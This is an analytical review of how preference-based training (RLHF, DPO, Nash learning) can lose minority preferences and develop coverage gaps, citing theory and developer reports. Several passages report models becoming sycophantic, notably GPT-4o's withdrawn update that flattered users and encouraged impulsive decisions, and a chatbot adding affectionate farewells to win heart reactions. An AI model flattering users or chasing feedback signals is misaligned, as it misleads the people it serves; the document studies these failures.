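Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by *distortion*. Each person gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each response, and the developers want to maximise the average. For a given population,

$$\text{distortion}=\frac{\text{average utility of the best allowed policy}}{\text{average utility of the learned policy}}.$$

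A distortion of 2 means the learned policy achieves half of what was possible. A training method's distortion is its highest distortion across all populations.

Raters choose by the Bradley–Terry model, each with their own utility function $u$. A rater chooses response $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(x)-u(y)))$, where $\eta$ measures how reliably raters choose the response they like better. If a rater chooses the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, $\eta$ is about 4.6.

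Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 19% of people give one response a utility of 1 and every other response 0, while the remaining 81% give that response 0 and every other response 0.1. At $\eta=4.6$, the first response wins almost exactly half of its comparisons with each of the others. The data look like a tie, although the first response provides about 2.3 times as much average utility. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each rater makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

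$$F=\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

which is 2.34 at this value of $\eta$.

| Setting | Single reward model | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on distance from the reference policy | more than $F$, at most $F^2$ | $F$ |
| Limited KL divergence | can grow exponentially with $\eta$ | $F$ |
| Limited KL divergence, correlated pairs | no upper bound | $F$ |

With no limit on the KL divergence, the worst case for a single reward model at $\eta=4.6$ is between 2.34 and 5.5.

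The exponential growth occurs when raters mostly compare responses that the KL limit prevents the policy from giving often. Suppose 96% of people give response Z a utility of 1, X 0.22 and Y 0, while the remaining 4% give Y 1 and both X and Z 0. The average utility of X is about five times that of Y, and X beats Y 70% of the time. But if Z makes up more than about 98.3% of the sampled responses, the reward model ranks Y above X, because Y beats Z slightly more often than X does. Z has the highest score, but if the reference policy almost never gives it, the KL limit keeps it rare, and training moves the policy from X to Y.

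Such a mismatch can arise when most of the comparison data come from another model. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the responses come from the reference policy itself, so their exponential bound is of little use for estimating distortion in the first round of on-policy training.

There is no upper bound when sampling is correlated, meaning that the choice of one response affects which response appears beside it. Gölz and colleagues build a chain of responses for three equal-sized groups, starting with one that gives each group a utility of one third. To make the next response, they take the group that likes the current one best, reduce its utility to zero, and give each of the other two groups a little less than half of what it lost.

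Two groups gain at each step, so each new response narrowly beats the previous one, but average utility falls. At $\eta=4.6$, the second response beats the first 50.7% of the time, and average utility falls from 0.333 to 0.326. The third response lowers it to 0.308.

If nearly all comparisons are between neighbours in the chain, the reward model scores each response above the one before it. The last response therefore gets the highest score even though it has the lowest average utility. A long enough chain brings that utility arbitrarily close to zero, so the distortion has no limit.

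Two independent samples from the same policy do not produce this pattern. Comparing each new policy only with its immediate predecessor could come closer to it, because the data would contain few direct comparisons between early and late responses. But the construction is a worst case, and Gölz and colleagues do not show that training leads to such a chain.

### Nash learning

Munos and colleagues propose *Nash learning from human feedback*, which does not give each response a score. Instead, a preference model takes two responses as input and predicts the chance that a random rater prefers the first. Training then looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average:

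$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\pi'}\ P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

This policy is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and the raters decide who wins. In the example with A, B and C, it always answers with A, because A beats both others. When the raters' combined preferences form a cycle, which can happen even if every rater is consistent, the equilibrium mixes several responses.

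A small change in the mix of raters can change which response a reward model scores highest. In one of the paper's examples, three groups of raters, nearly equal in size, have circular preferences when combined. The policy that maximises the reward always gives the first response if one group is slightly smaller than the others, and always gives the second if that group is slightly larger. The equilibrium stays close to one third for each response in both cases.

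Munos and colleagues expect Nash learning to depend less on where the responses come from because the preference model has a separate target for each pair. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, that share stays the same however often C appears in the data. A reward model has to fit all the comparisons with one score per response, and the compromise between them depends on how often each response appears. Munos and colleagues add that developers can keep a preference model between rounds and extend it with new comparisons, but have to retrain a reward model from scratch when the distribution of responses changes.

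The preference model still needs data on every pair that matters. With shares of 60%, 38% and 2%, about 456 of every 1,000 pairs compare A with B, 24 compare A with C and 15 compare B with C. That is enough to choose between A and B without data on C. But if C were a good response that early comparisons had underrated, the preference model would have as little data on it as a reward model would. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that with finite data, how well the model predicts a preference depends on how many comparisons developers have collected for similar pairs.

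In the bounds by Gölz and colleagues, the error from limited data depends on the number of comparisons multiplied by the square of the rarest response's share. If that share falls from 2% to 0.2%, the same guarantee requires about 100 times as many comparisons. Nash learning therefore removes the bias that sampling causes when data are plentiful, but it does not close coverage gaps.

The experiments by Munos and colleagues compared training algorithms rather than sources of responses, so they do not test the expected advantage. The researchers trained several policies to summarise text and had PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, compare the summaries. The best version of Nash learning beat a standard RLHF policy 59.8% of the time, but the researchers warn that the comparison is not fair because the two approaches rely on different learned models.

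### Averaging can hide a minority without a coverage gap

Nash learning does not protect minorities either. It always answers with A in the example, although 40% of raters rank A last. This happens even if every pair has thousands of comparisons, so a lack of data is not the cause. The developers have an accurate estimate of an average, but it does not show who disagrees or how strongly.

According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per rater cannot distinguish a population that doesn't care which of two responses it gets from one that splits evenly between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per rater can be enough under mild conditions, because they show which choices the same rater tends to make.

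Siththaranjan and colleagues try to detect disagreement among raters by using a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each response. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The method detected the conflicting aims from the choices alone. Developers can use a wide range of scores to spot disagreement, but only about kinds of response that raters have compared.

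If developers know which groups their users belong to, they can give different groups different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents an algorithm that guarantees a distortion close to $F$ for every group on a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap. Distortion here compares each group's result with that of the best single policy for the group. The guarantee is stronger when a group's members share a favourite.

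In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, the algorithm trained on one simulated comparison per person. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

The total number of comparisons needed grows slowly with the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of users. If that group has 5% of the users, the method needs ten times as many comparisons as it would if the group had 50%. The developers must also know which groups each person belongs to during training and use, so the method cannot help a minority that nobody has listed.

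The algorithm's sampling rule also prevents coverage gaps. The active version takes one response from the current policy and picks the other uniformly at random from the remaining candidates. With four coffees, each appears in at least a third of the comparisons, even if the policy has stopped recommending it. The rule requires a list of candidates, which a language model doesn't have.

### When the minority's responses become rare

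A coverage gap can form later, when training on the average makes the minority's preferred responses rare. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, calculate how quickly this can happen. If a share $p$ of raters prefers one of two responses, the best policy under the KL penalty satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

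If raters split 80:20 between two responses, the reference policy gives each response equal probability, and $\beta=0.1$, the trained policy gives the majority's response 99.9999% of the probability. The share of pairs that compare the two responses then falls from half to about two in a million.

Slocum and colleagues propose *soft preference learning*, which splits the KL penalty into two parts. One part, with strength $\alpha$, rewards variety, and the other, with strength $\beta$, keeps the policy close to what the reference would say. The best policy is then

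$$\pi(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}.$$

When $\alpha=1$ and the reference is even between two kinds of response, an 80:20 split among raters produces an 80:20 split in responses, and 32 of every 100 new pairs contain one response of each kind.

The formula also suggests that this method would stay stable over several rounds. If each round uses the latest policy as its reference, ordinary training at $\beta=0.1$ multiplies the odds of the majority's response by about a million per round. With this method, at $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the policy instead settles at about 82% for that response, because only a tenth of the previous policy's log-odds carries over.

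Slocum and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on a single fixed dataset, so their experiments do not test this prediction. Their method produced more varied responses than DPO, with less loss of quality than raising the sampling temperature caused. Quality fell when they set $\alpha$ too high, and the best results came from settings well short of proportional representation.

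Some disagreement among raters may be noise. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, and they note that much of this is probably random. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that the typical annotator in widely used datasets makes inconsistent choices on similar prompts. A policy that reproduces every split in the data would therefore reproduce mistakes along with minority opinions. Asking each rater several similar questions would help distinguish the two.

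No published experiment appears to have followed a minority preference through several rounds with real raters. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) used 971 comparisons by 60 simulated raters, split equally among three groups that preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. The language model stayed fixed while the reward model trained, so no group's preferred answers could become rarer. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) compared results for a minority and a majority while varying the minority's share, which does not show how a minority of constant size fares from round to round. The claim that responses a minority prefers disappear from the comparisons therefore rests on the formulas and on more general evidence that training narrows a policy's responses.

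### Whether varied raters widen coverage

If raters only choose between responses from the policy, recruiting more varied raters changes the preference probabilities, $P_{ij}$, but not the sampling distribution, $\mu$. To widen coverage, raters have to affect what the policy produces or add responses of their own.

Raters can extend coverage by writing different prompts. A question about fasting during pregnancy, for example, may draw out a religious answer that a general question about diet would not. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers extended coverage when they wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Different prompts help only if the policy gives the missing kind of response to at least some of them.

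Raters can also write responses. Suppose one in ten pairs compares a policy response with one the rater wrote, and 20% of raters write a kind of answer that the policy never gives. Two of every 100 pairs then include that kind of answer. As with other off-policy responses, the reward model could learn to recognise the style of the raters' responses instead of the kind of answer they give.

The evidence does not test either route directly. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work from 2026 in which the demographic make-up of the raters changed the trained model's behaviour, but that change could have come entirely from different labels on the same kinds of response. *Hidden Consensus* also notes that PRISM, the dataset Zhang and colleagues used in their training tests, drew on 1,500 people from 75 countries. PRISM's original responses still brought only small gains on traditional values, so having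 varied participants had not made up for a narrow set of responses.

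## What published datasets and training pipelines show

Several developers have trained in rounds on responses from their own recent models, the setting where a coverage gap could reinforce itself. Their reports describe practices that should weaken this effect, such as drawing responses from several models and keeping old comparisons. None of these reports measures what happened to rare kinds of response.

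### How developers collect comparisons

Meta's report on its chat models, *Llama 2* (2023), is an early and unusually full description of preference data collection. Raters wrote a prompt and chose between responses from two variants of the model, sampled at varying temperatures. Meta collected more than a million comparisons in weekly batches, gathering new ones from the latest models before each round of tuning. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds for the next generation, with each pair of responses coming from two different models. Some comparisons also included an edited version of the winning response, ranked above the original.

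Two later pipelines are well documented. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents an open model and its training data. By contrast, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a failed ChatGPT update, gives little detail on how the company collects comparisons.

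| Pipeline | Source of the compared responses | Reward model refreshed | Old comparisons kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2* | Two variants of the chat model | Repeatedly, as weekly batches arrived | Yes |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Two different models | In each of six rounds | Yes for the reward model; only the latest for DPO |
| Nie and colleagues | A pool of models, or rewriting prompts | About monthly in late 2024 | Yes |
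| *Olmo 3*, reasoning model | Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B | No reward model in the DPO stage | Single DPO stage |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o update | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, practitioners call data "on-policy" if it comes from any model in the current family, not only the latest checkpoint. The theorems about purely on-policy sampling therefore describe a stricter case than the one in these pipelines.

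The third version of Llama 2's policy was worse at writing rhyming poems than earlier versions, which resembles the loss of a rare kind of response. Up to that point, Meta had trained each version on the highest-scoring samples from the one just before it. Meta then added top samples from all earlier versions and reports that this fixed the problem, though it gives no figures. These samples were examples for the policy to imitate, so the episode does not show that the reward model had misjudged rhymes.

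Nie and colleagues come closest to tracking a reward model over several rounds. They trained four reward models, each on all the comparisons collected up to a given date, and tested each on four batches. The table shows accuracy on comparisons from existing conversations.

| Newest training data | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
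| October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each reward model did poorly on the next batch of comparisons, and the next reward model did much better after training on that batch. In live conversations between raters and the model, the September reward model agreed with raters on 50.3% of October's comparisons, about chance. Accuracy on old batches held up, as expected when developers keep the old data.

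The pattern supports frequent refreshing, but changes in the policy are probably not its only cause. Bai and colleagues saw a drop of only seven points between their earliest and later models. Meta's prompts and product changed too, and if the test pairs overlapped with the training pairs, memorisation would explain part of each recovery. The batches also follow the models in use, so the table cannot show how well any reward model judged responses that those models had stopped giving.

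Meta caught some errors in responses that had become common. Version 12 won 70.7% of comparisons with its predecessor according to a reward model trained on user traffic, but only 43.7% according to one trained on internal traffic. In a live test, one measure of user engagement fell by 2.9%. Emoji use had also risen sharply, and it fell after the team changed its guidelines for raters and its mix of data. Nie and colleagues call the process self-correcting, but this correction depended on measuring emoji use. They published no comparable measure of the kinds of answer that had become rare.

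The team reports one error that could have come from a coverage gap. The model often answered Hindi speakers in English, and the reward model scored the English answers higher. The team collected extra comparisons to correct this and changed the fine-tuning data. On a deliberately hard test set, such failures fell from 75% to 1.5%. The report does not explain why the English answers scored higher, so a shortage of Hindi responses is only one possible cause.

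*Olmo 3* avoids the loop in its preference stage because neither response comes from the policy. For the reasoning model, the developers took 200,000 prompts and always labelled a larger Qwen model's answer as better than a much smaller model's. Training Olmo to imitate the larger model's answers made it worse, but training it on the contrast between the two models' answers improved it. The developers then used reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, with programs and language models scoring new responses. Gaps in these judges' knowledge could still affect the policy, but no rater's comparisons are used to update the judges.

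Using responses from other models can also cause problems. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model whose rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO. The DPO data combined 125,000 pairs that labeled a stronger Qwen model's response as better than a weaker one's, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. Training on the strong-and-weak pairs alone produced more sycophantic agreement than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone. Always preferring the stronger model's response may have rewarded differences between the two Qwen models other than quality.

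### Pairs that take the same stance

A dataset can contain many different opinions and still give a reward model no evidence about which ones people prefer. In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues examined two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. UltraFeedback contains responses from various models, scored by GPT-4, and HH-RLHF comes from Bai and colleagues' work with crowdworkers.

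Bhatia and colleagues started with 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as abortion and immigration. They searched each dataset for similar entries and had GPT-4o estimate the probability that each response supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. They measured the distance between the probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses in each pair. For most pairs, the distance was very small. The paper shows the distances in histograms and gives no average. Most pairs differed mainly in style, such as length and tone, and the paper cites earlier audits with similar findings.

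The consequence for a reward model follows from the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose a response's score is $a\,s+b\,v$, where $s$ measures its style and $v$ is 1 if it supports a policy and −1 if it opposes it. The predicted choice between two responses depends only on

$$a(s_1-s_2)+b(v_1-v_2).$$

If both responses take the same stance, the second term is zero whatever $b$ is, so the comparisons can show how much raters care about style but don't constrain $b$. A reward model with $b=1$ and one with $b=-1$ fit such data equally well, even though the first scores a supportive answer 2 points above an otherwise identical opposing one and the second scores it 2 points below. More pairs of this kind would not help, even if some prompts had two supportive answers and others had two opposing ones, because no pair would compare a supportive answer with an opposing one.

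Bhatia and colleagues also trained models on these datasets, and their results are more mixed than their conclusion that preference training hardly changes a model's stances. They used DPO, a variant of it called SimPO, and PPO, the standard algorithm for training a policy on a reward model's scores. On abortion, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 5 to 11 points. On climate action, it rose by 1 point with DPO, 20 with PPO and 27 with SimPO. For comparison, an earlier stage of imitating ordinary chatbot conversations had raised neutral answers on immigration by 38 points in one model. A reward model with an unconstrained $b$ could produce a shift like PPO's on climate, and so could a preference for some style that supportive answers tend to have.

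To test whether the data or the algorithms limited the change in a model's stance, researchers had a Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. They labelled the supportive responses as preferred in one experiment and the opposing responses as preferred in another. On abortion, DPO raised the preferred stance in a three-billion-parameter Llama model by 84 points in one experiment and 90 in the other, while PPO moved it by no more than one point.

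The researchers attribute PPO's small effect to its KL penalty, and weakening the penalty did allow larger shifts. Rare sampling probably also contributed, because PPO can reward only responses that the policy generates, and this policy rarely generated any that favored one side. Neutral answers on abortion fell by about 86 percentage points under DPO, so at least about 86% of the model's answers on the topic must have been neutral at the start. DPO avoids this problem by training on supplied responses. Its learning rate was also 20 times higher than PPO's, so the experiment does not isolate the cause.

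PPO had much more effect on models that had first imitated Alpaca, a dataset with fewer neutral answers. It raised opposing answers by 16 to 54 points, depending on the topic. However, the paper gives these same figures for both its Llama and Qwen models, so one set is evidently a copying error.

### What users can tell a developer

Users of a released chatbot mostly judge the one answer they receive. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained to predict which of Meta AI's responses would get a heart reaction. Only about 0.1% of messages got one. At that rate, a kind of response that made up 2% of a million messages would get about 20 hearts, and one that made up 0.1% would get about one.

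The reward model's average score tracked overall popularity well, correlating at 0.95 with the change in heart reactions across ten versions of the chatbot. When the researchers gave the reward model more weight in training, heart reactions rose by 28% in a live test, but the policy also learned to add farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Nie and colleagues explain that such a habit can arise because users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and goodbyes are common. The reward model had plenty of examples of farewells but drew the wrong inference from the reactions, so more reactions of the same kind would not have corrected it.

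OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's longer account of 2 May attributes the model's sycophancy only partly to user ratings. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI said the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift because it can favour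 agreeable answers.

OpenAI does not say that the ratings alone caused the problem, that its comparisons lacked less agreeable answers, or that the problem grew over several rounds. The episode is evidence that a biased signal can do damage when it gets too much weight, but not that the data had a coverage gap.

OpenAI's release shows how the checks on a model can share a bias with its training. Offline tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the new reward signal used. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway.

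### Training on complaints

Unlike a rating, a complaint may show what the user would have preferred. Someone who replies that an answer was too general has described a response that the model did not give. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a training method based on such replies. It used a dataset of 88,920 ChatGPT conversations, of which GPT-4 had labelled about 12% as containing dissatisfaction and 5% as containing satisfaction.

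DRIFT uses the answer that disappointed the user as the rejected response. The current policy writes the preferred response after seeing the whole conversation, including the complaint and an instruction to improve, and no rater checks that this response is better. The policy then trains on these pairs with DPO, and the next round replaces the preferred responses with new ones.

A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, rose from 48.7 to 51.7 after two rounds. In a five-round test, it peaked at 52.5 in the fourth round and ended at 51.2. A version of iterative DPO that generated both answers from the policy scored below the starting model when trained on the full dataset.

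Much of the gain seems to come from contrasting the policy's own answers with weaker ones from elsewhere, so complaints may not be its main source. When the researchers used UltraFeedback instead of real complaints, keeping its rejected responses and replacing the preferred ones with fresh samples from the policy, the seven-billion-parameter model still gained 2.3 points. The 14-billion-parameter model gained 4.2, more than it had with the complaints. Always preferring the policy's own answers is the same one-sided labelling that let traits accumulate in Roe and colleagues' experiments, so it could also reinforce the policy's habits.

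Wang and colleagues report that DRIFT's responses covered more of the high-reward region than those of any other method tested. To find that region, they sampled 128 responses from each method for each of 50 prompts, mapped them by meaning and marked where high-reward responses were concentrated. But the map contained only these methods' responses, so an excellent answer that none of them gave would not appear on it. The test measures how varied the policy's answers are, but it does not measure whether the training comparisons covered what users wanted.

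### What a record of coverage would need

No developer appears to have published a record of how coverage changes from round to round in a deployed system, and outsiders cannot easily reconstruct one. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Public datasets such as Community Alignment show which responses people compared, but not how those comparisons changed a policy that then generated the next batch of responses.

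A useful record would start with a fixed set of prompts and several kinds of response to each, including kinds the policy rarely gives. Some of these responses would have to come from human writers or other models. After each round, the developers would report how often the policy gave each kind. With 10,000 samples, a fall from 2% to 0.7% would be a drop from about 200 responses to 70. They would also report how many new comparisons paired each kind with a different one, and which pairs they filtered out. Nie and colleagues, for example, filtered pairs by differences in length and emoji count, which could remove an unusual kind of answer before any rater saw it.

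The developers would then test every new reward model on the same outside pairs. About 400 pairs for each kind of response would give a standard error of roughly 2 points, small enough to detect a serious error. Each pair would need several raters. In one of Meta's tests, reward models trained on new comparisons scored about 59–60%, against 59% for an untrained one, when each test pair had a single label. On pairs where three raters agreed, they scored about 71% against 67%. The record should also keep split votes, because unanimous pairs leave out disagreements that would show a minority's preferences.

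A steady decline in accuracy on rare responses could have causes other than the loop, since prompts and raters also change. To test whether the loop was responsible, the developers would need a second run with the same prompts, number of labels and training method, but with the compared responses drawn from a fixed source. If errors on the rare kinds grew only in the run that sampled from its own policy, and those kinds also became rarer in that run, the comparison would show a self-reinforcing gap.
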